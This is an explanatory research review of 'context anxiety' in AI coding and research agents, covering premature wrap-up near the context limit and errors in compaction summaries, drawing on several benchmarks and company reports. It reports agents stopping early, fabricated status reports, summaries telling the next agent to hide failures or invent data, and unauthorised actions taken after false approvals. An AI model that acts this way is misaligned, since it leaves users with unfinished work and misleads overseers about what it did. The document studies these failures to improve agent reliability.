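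## Early wrap-up near the context limit

A feature list helps a fresh session that has no other record of how much work remains. It helps less with an agent that has the whole list in its context but stops before finishing because it expects to run out of context. This tendency is called context anxiety, and the best-known case is Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025.

### Cognition's account of Sonnet 4.5

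Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes moving the company's coding agent to the new model. Sonnet 4.5 was the first model Cognition had seen that tracked its own context window. As the window filled, the model summarised its progress and became quicker to settle on fixes and close out tasks. When it estimated that it was near the limit, it took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete, even with plenty of room left. It consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, though it gave very precise figures.

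Cognition first tried to prevent the behaviour with prompts. Instructions at the start of the conversation weren't enough, so the engineers repeated them at the end of the prompt. They then switched on a trial version of the million-token window but capped actual use at 200,000 tokens. With the apparent limit far away, the model behaved normally.

The trick works as an informal experiment, because the model still read at most 200,000 tokens and only the apparent distance to the limit changed. If long inputs alone had caused the shortcuts, the trick should not have stopped them. However, Cognition gives no counts and doesn't say whether the incomplete tasks ended with a claim of completion, so in some cases the model may have stopped early without claiming to be finished.

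Sonnet 4.5 also wrote notes to files without prompting, especially near the end of its context window. When Cognition relied on these notes instead of its own summaries, performance fell. The notes sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details. In the hotel project, a note that shortened "build the site described in the specification" to "build a booking site" would omit the reference to the specification and its twelve features.

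### Why a reset helped when compaction did not

Anthropic's post on harness design reports that Sonnet 4.5 showed context anxiety so strongly that compaction alone was not enough for long tasks. The post explains that the anxiety can persist after compaction because the same agent continues on a shortened history, without the clean slate that a context reset provides.

This is a little puzzling, because compaction also frees most of the window. Timing may partly explain it. Claude Code, for example, compacts only when the window is nearly full, so the agent first works through a long stretch in which the limit looks close, and a single closing message during that stretch ends the run. Suppose the hotel agent has used 170,000 of its 200,000 tokens when it finishes the fifth feature. If it wraps up there, it never reaches the compaction that would have freed the space. A summary could also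 prolong the problem by recording that the agent is short of space and should finish soon.

In Anthropic's harness, each session began with an almost empty context window. An early wrap-up also did less damage there, because the harness started another session anyway and the agent then found the remaining features in the list. The resets may therefore have helped partly by restarting the agent after it stopped. Anthropic doesn't separate this effect from that of the empty window.

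Anthropic says resets make the harness more complex, use more tokens and add waiting time, but it gives no figures. Every new session has to repeat the start-up routine before it can build anything. The handoff must also contain enough information for the next agent to continue, or that agent may treat the finished part as the whole project.

### Opus 4.5 and the "dead weight"

*Scaling Managed Agents* reports that when Anthropic ran the same harness on Claude Opus 4.5, the behaviour was "gone" and the resets had become "dead weight". The harness-design post says only that Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the behaviour. Its author dropped the resets and ran the next harness as one continuous session with automatic compaction.

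Neither post says how often either model stopped early. The next harness also added a planner and a separate evaluator, so its results don't isolate the effect of dropping the resets.

The two models may also differ in context awareness, a feature that lets a model track how much of its context window remains. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, its guide to current models, lists Sonnet 4.5 and three other Sonnet and Haiku models as having the feature, but no Opus model. If Opus 4.5 lacked it, the model may have wrapped up early less often because it had less information about the limit, rather than because its training changed how it responds to one.

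The "dead weight" remark also concerns only context anxiety. Anthropic's harness-design post says resets also help because models tend to lose coherence as the window fills. The guide still suggests considering a fresh window instead of compaction, because recent models are very good at working out a project's state from its files.

### Telling the model what happens at the limit

Anthropic's October 2025 prompting guide suggested telling the model if the harness compacts its context, a simpler remedy than resets. Without that information, the guide warned, Claude may try to wrap up as the limit approaches. The sample prompt explains that compaction will let the work continue, tells the model not to stop because of its token budget, and asks it to save its progress before the context refreshes. The current guide repeats this advice almost word for word.

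Wrapping up is sensible when the run will end once the context window is full, because a hotel site with five working features and clear notes is more useful than one with a sixth feature half built and no notes. It is a mistake when the harness would have extended the run.

Anthropic's advice for newer models suggests that early wrap-up has become rarer but still occurs. *Prompting Claude Fable 5* reports that in very long sessions the model occasionally suggests a new session, offers to summarise and hand off, or trims its own work. This happens most often when the harness shows the model a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic recommends hiding the countdown or, failing that, telling the model that it has ample context left.

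Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* describes turns that end with a plan for the next step, or with a request for permission that the user has already given. Its suggested prompt includes the line "Do not stop because the context or session is long." These turns stop early, but many of them don't falsely claim that the work is finished. For example, a user who reads "Next, I'll add cancellations" can see that cancellations are missing.

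The Fable 5 guide treats false progress reports as a separate problem. It recommends telling the model to check each claim against a tool result from the session, and says that this nearly eliminated fabricated status reports in Anthropic's tests. A harness that removes context anxiety may therefore still need a safeguard against false claims.

### Measuring context anxiety in reasoning traces

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) set out to measure context anxiety systematically in *Lost in Context*. Their main task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the required answer grows from 3 moves for 2 disks to 4,095 for 12. Six models each received 30 puzzles at each of nine sizes and had to write out every move.

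A separate language model then searched each reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, for statements that the full answer would be too long or impractical to write out. Igbinedion and colleagues called a failure anxiety-driven if the tested model gave up and cited such a reason, and capability-driven if it tried and got the answer wrong.

By this measure, anxiety accounted for 73.4% of failures by Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66.3% by DeepSeek R1, but only 10.7% by Sonnet 4.5, the second-lowest share of the six models. The low share is surprising because Sonnet 4.5 made context anxiety well known. The difference is probably that the detector flags worry about the length of one answer, whereas Cognition saw the model react to its context window filling up over a long session.

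The detector is also rough. Three people checked 50 traces and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Compared with their consensus, the detector wrongly flagged 21.2% of the traces without anxiety and missed 20% of those with it.

To estimate how anxiety relates to accuracy, Igbinedion and colleagues fitted this equation:

Y = α + βC + μ + γ + ε

Y is accuracy, C indicates whether anxiety was detected in the trace, and ε is the remaining error. The terms μ and γ are the baselines for each model and each number of disks. The estimate for β was −0.153, so for the same model and number of disks, accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower when anxiety was detected.

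Correct answers with anxiety were also about 2,300 tokens longer, an increase of 54%. They were shorter only in a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid with obstacles, where traces with anxiety were also less accurate. The paper presents the two tasks as showing the same pattern, but their length results are opposite. The accuracy comparison on the grids is unadjusted, so larger grids could have caused both the anxiety and the errors.

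### Does the worry cause the failure?

The Hanoi analysis addresses the simplest version of that objection by comparing puzzles with the same number of disks. These puzzles should be about equally hard because they differ mainly in the labels and roles of the pegs.

The equation still assumes the gap between any two models is the same at every puzzle size. But o4-mini and DeepSeek R1 both solved every three-disk puzzle, while with eight disks o4-mini solved 61% and R1 only 29%. A single baseline for R1 therefore understates its difficulty with eight disks. If R1 also expresses more worry at that size, the equation will count some of its ordinary errors as effects of anxiety.

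Some of the worry was justified. Igbinedion and colleagues estimate that the Claude models use about 25 tokens per move, so a 12-disk answer, which takes 4,095 moves, needs about 102,000 tokens. Both Claude models had an output cap of 64,000. A Claude model that called the full 12-disk answer too long was correct, so giving up at that size is poor evidence of misplaced doubt.

Igbinedion and colleagues argue that models give up because they overestimate the tokens a task needs. Models overestimated by 24% when their traces showed anxiety and underestimated by 19% when the traces didn't. But the models made these estimates after answering, when asked to count the tokens in the finished solution, so the estimates can't show that a wrong forecast came before the decision to give up.

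Igbinedion and colleagues came closest to testing cause, in a training experiment with GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model. They trained one copy on reasoning traces that led to correct answers and showed no anxiety. They trained a second copy on the same amount of data from correct traces in general, including anxious ones. The table gives each copy's accuracy on puzzle sizes and grids that the first copy had not trained on.

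| Task | Before training | All correct traces | Correct traces without anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 disks | 76.7% | 46.7% | 83.3% |
| 7 disks | 3.3% | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| 5×5 grid | 3.3% | 23.3% | 30.0% |

With 30 puzzles per size, the five-disk scores correspond to 23 correct answers without training, 14 after training on unfiltered traces and 25 after training with the anxious traces removed. The filtering made a large difference there, although the result was only two puzzles better than no training. On the grids, the unfiltered traces produced most of the gain. The filter may also have selected traces that were better in other ways, such as by tracking the disks more systematically. The experiment shows that training can change the behaviour and suggests that the worry does some harm, but it doesn't establish how much.

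None of this work measured completion claims. The models answered a single question without tools or files. A model that says its answer is too long to write out has also disclosed that the answer is incomplete.

### Models that compact their own history

In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) use "context anxiety" for a different behaviour, compacting while there is still plenty of room. They worked with NOOA, an open-source harness from NVIDIA that lets the model replace part of its history with a summary. Four models did document research and machine learning tasks under fixed context budgets, with an indicator showing how much of the budget they had used. The models were normally instructed to consider compacting only at 85%. Devoto and colleagues also ran them without that instruction and recorded how full the context was at the first compaction.

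| Model | Budget in tokens | Median with instruction | Median without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 128K | about 84% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 256K | 83% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 128K | almost never compacted | 16% |

The fourth model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was less sensitive to the instruction. Opus 5.5 typically first compacted after using only 16% of its budget, or about 20,000 tokens, with more than 100,000 left.

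Compacting early differs from claiming completion because the run continues afterward. A hotel agent that compacts after building the login page still has eleven features to build, and a good summary will list them. A model that compacts early may just be saving tokens. At a 32K budget, Kimi processed 41% fewer input tokens when it managed its own context than when the harness did, and scored slightly higher.

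Early compaction can still do harm, since each summary is another chance to lose or misstate something. At budgets of 128K and above, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower without the timing instruction than when the harness handled compaction. GPT and Opus showed no comparable change. The two benchmarks contain only 90 questions and 22 competitions, so small differences could be noise.

At a 64K budget, the harness warned models when they neared the limit. Opus 5.5 usually acknowledged the warning and gave its final answer, while the other models mostly compacted and continued. Devoto and colleagues don't report how many of Opus's answers came too soon. At small budgets, Opus scored lower than in its harness-managed runs, which is consistent with premature answers. But the harness also deleted the oldest events when a request exceeded the budget, and this could also have lowered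 the scores. Still, the result makes it hard to conclude that Anthropic's Opus models no longer show context anxiety.

### Competing explanations

A simple calculation shows how training could produce early wrap-up. Let s be the reward for stopping now, v the reward for finishing the whole task, and f the agent's estimated chance of finishing before the window runs out. If running out earns nothing, stopping is the better choice when:

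s > f × v

Suppose a partly built hotel website earns 0.4 and a finished one earns 1. The agent should stop if its chance of finishing in time is below 40%. If the harness compacts the history, a full context window no longer ends the run, so the chance of finishing should be much higher and the agent should usually continue. A model doesn't need to calculate this, since training could instil a habit that follows the same logic.

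A wrong estimate of the remaining budget would make f too low. Cognition's observations support this explanation, because Sonnet 4.5 underestimated its remaining tokens and behaved normally when the limit appeared further away. But a countdown should correct a wrong estimate, and in Fable 5 a countdown is the most common trigger for early wrap-up, so the explanation must also cover how models respond to a limit they can see.

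*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) may help explain that response. It identified patterns of activity in Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts. The Transmitter reports that a pattern for "desperate" became active when the model recognised that it had used much of its budget, and that the model then reasoned that it needed to be efficient. According to The Decoder, such patterns can also push the model towards coding shortcuts under pressure. Together, these findings suggest that a shrinking budget could lead to careless work, but they don't show that the pattern makes an agent end a task, or what kind of training created it.

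Training that rewards finishing could make s too high. If graders reward work that looks complete, the model gets more reward for stopping early than it should. Kimi K3's training penalised overly long runs, and Devoto and colleagues conjecture that this taught the model to save tokens even when it has space. Kellogg (2025), in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, guesses that Anthropic trained the habits of Claude Code into Sonnet 4.5. Cognition similarly inferred that training had taught the model to monitor its token use, based on its note-taking and its more cautious tool use near the limit. All of these are outsiders' inferences from behaviour, and none is based on a comparison of the same model with and without the suspected training.

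Training on short contexts is the least tested explanation, and it could work in two ways. A model might become unreliable at context lengths that were rare in its training. Its shortcuts should then depend on how much text it has processed, but Cognition's million-token trick is evidence against that. Alternatively, the model might have trained in runs that ended at the context limit and learned to finish before the limit, wherever it was set. This second explanation fits the trick better. A developer could test it by training two copies of a model, one in runs that end at the limit and one in runs that continue after compaction, and comparing how often each stops early as the displayed limit changes.

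## How a summary changes the rest of the task

After a compaction, the agent works from the summary instead of its own history, so a mistake in the summary can affect everything it does next. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harm this does on tasks that the agent could reliably solve with its history intact.

### One cut, twelve summarisers

The benchmark has 200 tasks. In 96 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the agent fixes a reported problem in an open-source project, and the fix counts as working if it passes the project's tests. In another 79 tasks, the agent searches the web for facts that are hard to find. The remaining 25 are office tasks from an in-house collection. Claude Opus 4.8 did the coding and search tasks, and GPT-5.5 in Codex did the office tasks. Chen and colleagues kept only tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs.

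For each task, one successful run was cut after 25%, 50% or 75% of its actions. Twelve models then each summarised the history before the cut in about a tenth as many characters.

The agent received the full original task, the summary and an instruction to continue. It resumed from the environment as it was at the cut and could take at most T − b further actions, the number the original run had left. A continuation counted as a success only if the agent finished within that budget and its result passed the check. Each summary was used for three continuations.

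On average, 56.7% of continuations succeeded. Claude Opus 5 wrote the most useful summaries, with 68.5% of continuations succeeding, and Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro wrote the least useful, with 46.0%. The table gives success rates for coding and search, including runs in which the agent received neither history nor summary. Rates for runs with a summary are averaged over the twelve models.

| What the agent had | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
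|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: original repository, no summary | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |
| Coding: saved repository, no summary | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Coding: saved repository and summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |
| Search: no summary | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% |
| Search: summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |

After later cuts, coding continuations did better and search continuations did worse. Each task had only one cut, so the columns cover different tasks, matched by length.

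### The cost of a tight budget

In the first row of the table, the agent started the task from scratch. It had already solved each of these tasks three times, and the main change was the number of actions it could take. With three quarters of the original actions, it succeeded 48.5% of the time, and with one quarter, 15.6%. Luck explains some of the drop, since three successes don't guarantee a fourth, but the smaller budget must explain most of it.

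The same budget applied to every continuation with a summary. An agent with its full history would sometimes exceed it too, because a second attempt can be longer than the first. Chen and colleagues report no control group of agents with full histories, so the 43.3% failure rate is an upper limit on the share of continuations that failed because of compaction.

The budget may also explain much of the decline in search. Between the earliest and latest cuts, success fell by 18.3 percentage points with a summary and by 19.5 points without one. The summary added 26 to 27 points at every cut. Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing amount of evidence that exists only in the history. In support, they found no significant link between the remaining budget and success among search tasks cut at the same stage, but with only 26 or 27 tasks per stage, they could easily have missed one.

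### The repository as a record of progress

A coding agent's edits survive compaction because they are on disk. When Chen and colleagues restored the repository to its state at the cut but gave the agent no account of the earlier work, it still solved 66.7%, 58.1% and 71.9% of the tasks. After the latest cut, it had about five actions left on a typical task.

The success rate was higher from the saved repository than from the original one, by 18.2 points at the earliest cut and 56.3 points at the latest. The gap widened mostly because the agent that started from scratch did worse as its budget shrank, with its success rate falling by 32.9 points. The success rate from the saved repository rose by only 5.2 points, so the wider gap doesn't show that the repository became far more valuable as work proceeded.

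Whether the agent had edited a file before the cut is a better sign of the repository's value. Continuations with a summary succeeded 86.9% of the time when it had and 53.0% when it hadn't. The share of tasks with an edit rose from 30% at the earliest cut to 71% and 88% at the later two. Applying the two average success rates to these shares predicts 63%, 77% and 83% success at the three cuts, close to the actual 64.0%, 72.7% and 86.1%. The rise in coding success is therefore about what we would expect if the main change was that more of the fix was already on disk. Easier tasks may also get an early edit, so the edit itself may not explain the whole difference. Among tasks with an edit, running tests before the cut made almost no difference.

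The summary made no clear difference at the earliest cut and added about 14 points at the other two. It can include information that the code doesn't show, such as rejected approaches and the next step. In one coding task, the agent had found a helper but hadn't yet used it in an edit, so the discovery existed only in the history.

These results support keeping work on disk, but they come from tasks with a single problem to fix and a full description that stays in the context. In a project with many features, such as Anthropic's claude.ai clone, the repository is a good record of what exists but not of what is missing.

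### Omission against distortion

A summary can omit work or distort its status. If it leaves out the hotel site's confirmation e-mails, the agent may waste work by building them again. If it lists the e-mails as finished when they haven't been tested, it could lead to a false completion claim.

To compare the two, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol read each history and list what an agent would need to continue, an average of 28 items per task. The model then checked every summary against the list. The summaries preserved 69.1% of the items, omitted 25.3% and distorted 5.6%. The model separately labelled what the agent did next, without seeing the summary. The researchers reviewed some of these labels but don't report how often they agreed with them.

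The study concludes that omissions make the agent repeat work and exhaust its budget, whereas distortions can make it treat tentative evidence as conclusive and stop early. The evidence for the claim about omissions is fairly good. In failed continuations, agents repeated finished work 18.2 percentage points more often when the summary had omitted an important fact, and 13.8 points more often when it had lost or misreported progress.

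Early stops were much rarer. Chen and colleagues use "early failure" for any unsuccessful continuation that ends before the agent runs out of actions, including those where it submits a wrong result. The table shows how failures ended in each domain. The last column is the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that came early.

| Domain | Average success | Failures that exhausted the budget | Failures that came early | Early failures among all continuations |
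|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 43.2% | 91.6% | 8.4% | 4.8% |
| Coding | 74.2% | 92.0% | 8.0% | 2.1% |
| Office work | 32.0% | 97.7% | 2.3% | 1.6% |

About one coding continuation in 50 ended early and wrong. This probably understates the risk for an agent with plenty of time, because an agent with five actions left has little chance to stop early, and a wrong submission on the last permitted action is counted as running out of budget. Early failures made up 14.8% of coding failures after the earliest cut and at most 2% after later cuts.

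The link between distortion and early failure is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The next table shows how often each kind of error appeared in the summaries that preceded the two kinds of failure, across all three domains.

| Error in the summary | Early failures | Exhausted budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Important fact missing | 47.8% | 48.8% |
| Fact contradicts the history | 40.3% | 35.2% |
| Open guess presented as settled | 56.7% | 46.0% |
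| Progress lost or misreported | 55.2% | 44.6% |
| Goal or constraint changed or lost | 25.4% | 24.3% |

Missing facts were equally common before early failures and other failures. Guesses presented as settled were 10.7 points more common before early failures, but the percentages for that group fit just 67 cases, out of roughly 1,040 failures. With so few cases, a gap this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time even if the two groups didn't differ. If the gap is real, it is still modest, since about 8% of failed continuations ended early when the summary had presented a guess as settled, compared with about 5% when it hadn't.

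Misreported progress is the error closest to a false "done", but its row also includes finished work that the summary left out, so the figures can't show whether unfinished work listed as complete is especially likely to stop an agent. They are also of little use for estimating how often summaries contain entries with no basis in the history, which the next section covers.

The annotation label closest to premature completion claims covers agents that bypassed a pending obligation or claimed to have completed it. This was the rarest of seven recorded behaviours, occurring in 9.8% of the failed continuations where the label applied. It was 4.2 percentage points more common when the summary had presented a guess as settled. For comparison, agents repeated finished work in 54.8% of failed continuations.

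### A guess that became an answer

Two search tasks show how an agent can stop early after compaction. In one, the agent must name a girls' school that merged with a boys' school in the 1990s to form a new school. The new school has a Latin name and is in a town whose history goes back to the second half of the 19th century.

Just before the cut, after 10 of 41 actions, the original agent found Emmanuel College in Warrnambool, Australia. The college was formed in 1991 from St Ann's College and a boys' school, but "Emmanuel" is a Hebrew name, so the agent kept looking. It eventually found Veritas College in South Africa, which led it to the correct answer, the Convent of Our Lady of Mercy.

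Emmanuel College was a promising but doubtful candidate in GLM 5.3 Flash's history, but the model's summary listed it under the heading "Answer Identified". The agent that continued from this summary ran one check, said all details were confirmed and submitted St Ann's College as its second action, with 29 actions left.

A more careful summary by Kimi K3 didn't prevent the mistake. The summary included the fact that the name was Hebrew, so the agent rejected Emmanuel College. The agent also ruled out a second school, partly because it had formed from three schools instead of two, but twenty actions later it submitted that school's predecessor. Ten of the twelve summaries led mostly to early failures. The other two kept several possibilities open and led to the right answer, although in one case the agent reached it by finding a web page that reproduced the benchmark question.

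Failures on the other task are harder to attribute to the summary. Eleven of the twelve summaries led mostly to early failures, usually after 29 to 70 of the 140 available actions, even though Chen and colleagues judged all twelve faithful to the earlier search. They suggest that the summaries lost an unstated rule to test an answer against the most telling clue before submitting it. But the original agent ran that test only after the cut, so it is unclear what a better summary would have contained.

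By the reported rates, these two questions accounted for nearly half of all early failures in search, so a different selection of questions could have given a very different early failure rate.

Summarising can also help. In a third search task, the original agent had read about 700,000 characters of mostly search results without settling on a candidate. While summarising them, GPT-5.6-Sol noticed a relevant article that the agent had never opened. Here too the summary included a probable answer, but it marked that answer as still needing confirmation. The next agent confirmed it and finished in three actions, whereas the original had needed 49.

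### Short histories and severe compression

The coding runs in CompAct-Bench are far shorter than those in which compaction normally occurs. They average 8,800 tokens in total, and the history before the cut averages 2,300 to 5,500. A tenth of that is 230 to 550 tokens, or a few paragraphs. Claude Code with a 200,000-token window would not compact until the history was more than 30 times as long. A tenth of that history would be close to 20,000 tokens, enough to list every feature of the hotel site with its test results.

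The agent also lost all of its recent messages, whereas most of the harnesses in the first section keep at least some of them. The summarising prompt was a general request to preserve key facts, decisions and tool results, without separate headings for finished and unfinished work. Such headings might have prevented some of the errors.

Each model revised its summary repeatedly to reach the target length, and Claude Opus 5 needed almost 12 calls per summary on average. In the first phase, each draft drew only on the previous one, so a model that introduced an error had nothing to check it against. This method makes the twelve models easier to compare, but it may create errors that a single-pass summary would avoid.

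In other respects, the benchmark is easier than a long project. Each run includes only one compaction, so the benchmark doesn't test whether errors build up over many. An agent that loses its notes on a small bug can also reconstruct them in a few steps, which is much harder after days of work on a large codebase.

### Why compacted and uncompacted runs are hard to compare

*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a simpler comparison, in which agents worked normally and runs that had a compaction were compared with those that didn't, and explains why it is misleading. Five models attempted 1,050 tasks in simulated businesses, such as publishing a set of linked documents or planning repairs. The harness compacted the history when it reached about 200,000 tokens.

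| | No compaction | At least one compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,116 | 1,734 |
| Average share of goals completed | 37.0% | 71.3% |
| Tasks fully completed | 23.4% | 41.1% |
| Average tool calls | 303 | 1,159 |

Agents succeeded almost twice as often in runs with compaction, but as Liu and colleagues point out, this comparison can't show that compaction helps. An agent that quits early never produces enough history to trigger a compaction, so its failure is counted among the runs without one. Averaging over groups that shared the same business, workload and model, as they did, doesn't solve the problem, because early quitters also go uncompacted within each group.

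The effect can hide harm from compaction. Suppose 100 agents start the hotel project. Forty quit before the first compaction, all with unfinished sites. Of the other 60, 36 finish the site and 24 fail, 12 of them because of a bad summary. The compacted runs succeed 60% of the time and the uncompacted runs never do, even though bad summaries caused a fifth of the compacted runs to fail.

In one benchmark run, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted its final answer after completing 11 of the 81 required pages, before any compaction. It had used 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool calls. When prompted to confirm that it was sure, it submitted again without doing more work. Agents had instructions to state accurately what remained unfinished, but Liu and colleagues don't report what this final answer claimed. The agent clearly stopped early, but it may not have falsely claimed to be finished.

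Such stops became more common as tasks grew. On the smallest tasks, 2.4% of failed final answers came with less than a quarter of the goals completed and more than half of the tool calls unused. On the largest tasks, the share was 54.0%. The harness also seems to matter. On 50 finance tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded nine times in the benchmark's own harness and 42 times in Codex, but the two setups differed in both their tools and how they managed context, so the cause is unclear. A poor fit between model and tools can by itself end a run early. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, a developer's account of using open-weight models as coding agents, Jain (2026) reports that some models described a command in prose instead of calling the tool. In the basic agent loop, a message without a tool call ends the run.

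Liu and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, using only steps that came after a compaction. They compared steps that needed earlier results still in the context word for word with steps that needed results that compaction had removed. This excluded runs that stopped before their first compaction, which could have skewed the comparison.

When the results were still in the context, the agent's first attempt passed the business check 84.5% of the time, compared with 77.2% when they were gone. After further attempts, the gap narrowed to about two points (91.8% against 89.8%), but agents without the results needed twice as many extra checks. The steps may have differed in difficulty, so this doesn't prove that losing the results caused the gap, but the pattern fits the omissions in CompAct-Bench. Agents could usually recover missing information from the business records, and the main effect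 of losing it was extra work.

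## What compaction summaries add to the record

Chen and colleagues measured omissions and distortions in summaries. A summary can also contain entries that nothing in the history supports, because most harnesses prompt the compressor to write more than a record of what happened. Min and Chen counted such entries in summaries written under a prompt from OpenClaw, the open-source agent, and traced failed runs to them.

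### Prompts that ask for a plan

In October 2026, Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from the official repositories and documentation of agent systems. They took more than one prompt from some systems, including OpenClaw. Of the 29 prompts, 18 include a request for the decisions made, 17 for the remaining work, and 14 for both, so 21 include at least one of the two. They left out Claude Code because Anthropic doesn't publish its prompt.

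*Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces Codex's prompt, which calls for "What remains to be done (clear next steps)". Codex then puts a note above the summary directing the next model to build on the earlier work and "avoid duplicating work". This saves effort but also discourages the model from rerunning a test that the summary wrongly lists as passed. Hermes doesn't call for next steps, and its note directs the agent to treat the summary as background, not as instructions.

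The compressor infers the next step from the request and the state of the code. In the hotel project, a test run might return "14 passed", but no tool returns "build cancellations next". If the compressor misreads the request, its mistake goes into the same summary as the test results, and the agent can't easily tell them apart.

### How many entries had a source

Min and Chen ran GPT-5.6 Luna three times on each of 90 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps in which an agent might send a text message or refund a payment. The same model wrote the summaries. These tasks are short, so the harness compacted the history at about 4,000 tokens, far below the thresholds of real harnesses. The runs produced 667 summaries with 26,881 entries (bullet points).

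For each entry, a keyword search looked for possible source passages in the tool outputs. A judge model called Jev, which returns a probability instead of text, then received the entries with those passages, the latest exchange, the previous summary and the task. It estimated how likely each entry was to contain information from a tool output or the previous summary, rather than only plans, decisions or interpretations of the task. Entries that scored below 50% counted as unsupported.

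| Section of the summary | Entries | Without a source |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers, such as file paths | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |
| All | 26,881 | 17.9% |

The figure for pending requests is high partly because OpenClaw copies the user's task to the top of that section in every summary. The task doesn't count as a source, since the agent can still read it in the fixed prompt, so the copies count as unsupported even though they are accurate. These 667 copies could make up about half of the section.

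Jev also misses many sources. To test it, Min and Chen had language models annotate 300 decisions and to-dos under a written protocol. When Jev found a source, it was right 96.9% of the time, but it found one for only 64.2% of the entries that had one, so the shares in the table are upper bounds.

They may be far too high for decisions and to-dos. The paper doesn't state how many of the 298 sampled entries the annotators found unsupported, but its other figures imply 53, or about 18%. Only that number is consistent with the paper's report that 24 entries were wrong and that entries were correct 92.2% of the time with a source and 90.6% without one. At the error rates above, Jev would have marked about 46% of the sample as unsupported.

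The same figures show that a missing source is weak evidence that an entry is false. For example, a plan can be sensible even if no tool output contains it.

The unsupported share fell from 29.2% at the first compaction to 12.6% from the third onwards, partly because the previous summary counts as a source. If M₁ lists the hotel's confirmation e-mails as done, the judge will find a source for the same claim in M₂, even if nobody has tested the e-mails. The number of unsupported decisions and to-dos stayed at about four per summary.

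The prompt in this analysis has no heading for finished work, so the counts can't show how often a summary lists unfinished work as complete.

### From a summary entry to a failed run

The agent failed 44 of its 270 runs. Min and Chen excluded nine from a scenario with a faulty reference solution. For the other 35, language models identified the action that caused the failure and checked whether that action carried out an entry in the summary. In 29 runs it did. Of these 29 entries, 22 had no support in any tool output, 3 contradicted a tool output, and 4 were supported.

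Most of these failures were unrelated to completion claims. In 15 runs, the compressor rewrote a constraint. For example, a user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into a to-do to send the friend "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sent every title in the user's note, including those the friend hadn't asked for. In five runs, the summary added a deliverable the user hadn't requested, and in three it included a false statement about the state of the apps.

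The remaining group of six includes both summaries that presented a partial result as complete and runs in which the agent stuck to an earlier choice, but the paper doesn't give separate counts. These were app tasks, so the agent had no repository or test suite to check the summary against.

The 35 failures came from only ten scenarios, and nine of the 15 rewritten constraints came from one of them. When Min and Chen counted each combination of scenario and failure pattern once, 15 of 19 cases followed a summary entry.

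If an agent followed a summary entry and then failed, the entry didn't necessarily cause the failure. Agents presumably carry out to-dos in successful runs too, but the paper gives no comparable figure for those runs. The same model wrote the summary and acted on it, so it might have misread the request even with its history intact. In a separate set of 168 AppWorld tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna failed 15.9% of its runs with the full history and 23.2% with OpenClaw's summaries. On balance, compaction explains about a third of the failures with summaries, far less than 29 out of 35 would suggest.

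*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) tested causation more directly by restarting agents from the moment of compaction with suspect sentences replaced by neutral filler. It studied false statements about permissions in simulated record-keeping, reporting and coding tasks. In the main check on new tasks, 0.1% and 1.3% of summaries by two small open models contained a false approval, and 1.2% and 2.4% contained an invented restriction.

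Removing false approvals from summaries reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 out of 120 runs, although Chu had not planned this pooled analysis in advance. In a smaller later set, the number fell from 17 to 11 out of 48. Removing invented restrictions had little effect in the planned test, where agents asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and in 119 without the restrictions. When the summary stated the true permission instead, they asked in only 43. Deleting a false statement may not help if the agent still lacks the correct information.

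Many of the false restrictions also began before compaction. In the tasks Chu used to develop the study, 46 of the 64 false restrictions had already appeared in the agent's reasoning, often as guesses that the compressor then added to the record.

An OpenAI report that Chu cites bears more directly on false completion claims. It describes summaries containing instructions for the next agent to hide failures or to invent missing data without disclosing it. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's compaction summaries and 0.27% of another's. These summaries came from training, and the company reports that better grading lowered the rate in later runs.

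### Deleting entries without a source

Min and Chen used their judge to repair summaries in a method called Source-Judged Compaction. After the compressor writes its summary as usual, the harness splits it into entries, retrieves possible evidence for each and has Jev score them all in one request. It deletes every entry that scores below 50% and leaves the rest unchanged. The agent continues from the shortened summary, which also becomes the previous summary at the next compaction. The harness repeats the process at every compaction because the compressor keeps writing new unsupported entries.

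The main test measured how many tasks the agent solved in all three runs. It used AppWorld and OfficeBench, a set of 95 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and e-mail.

| Benchmark and model | Full history | OpenClaw summary | Summary after deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6% | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8% | 55.4% | 62.5% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8% | 68.4% | 73.7% |
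| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6% | 74.7% | 76.8% |

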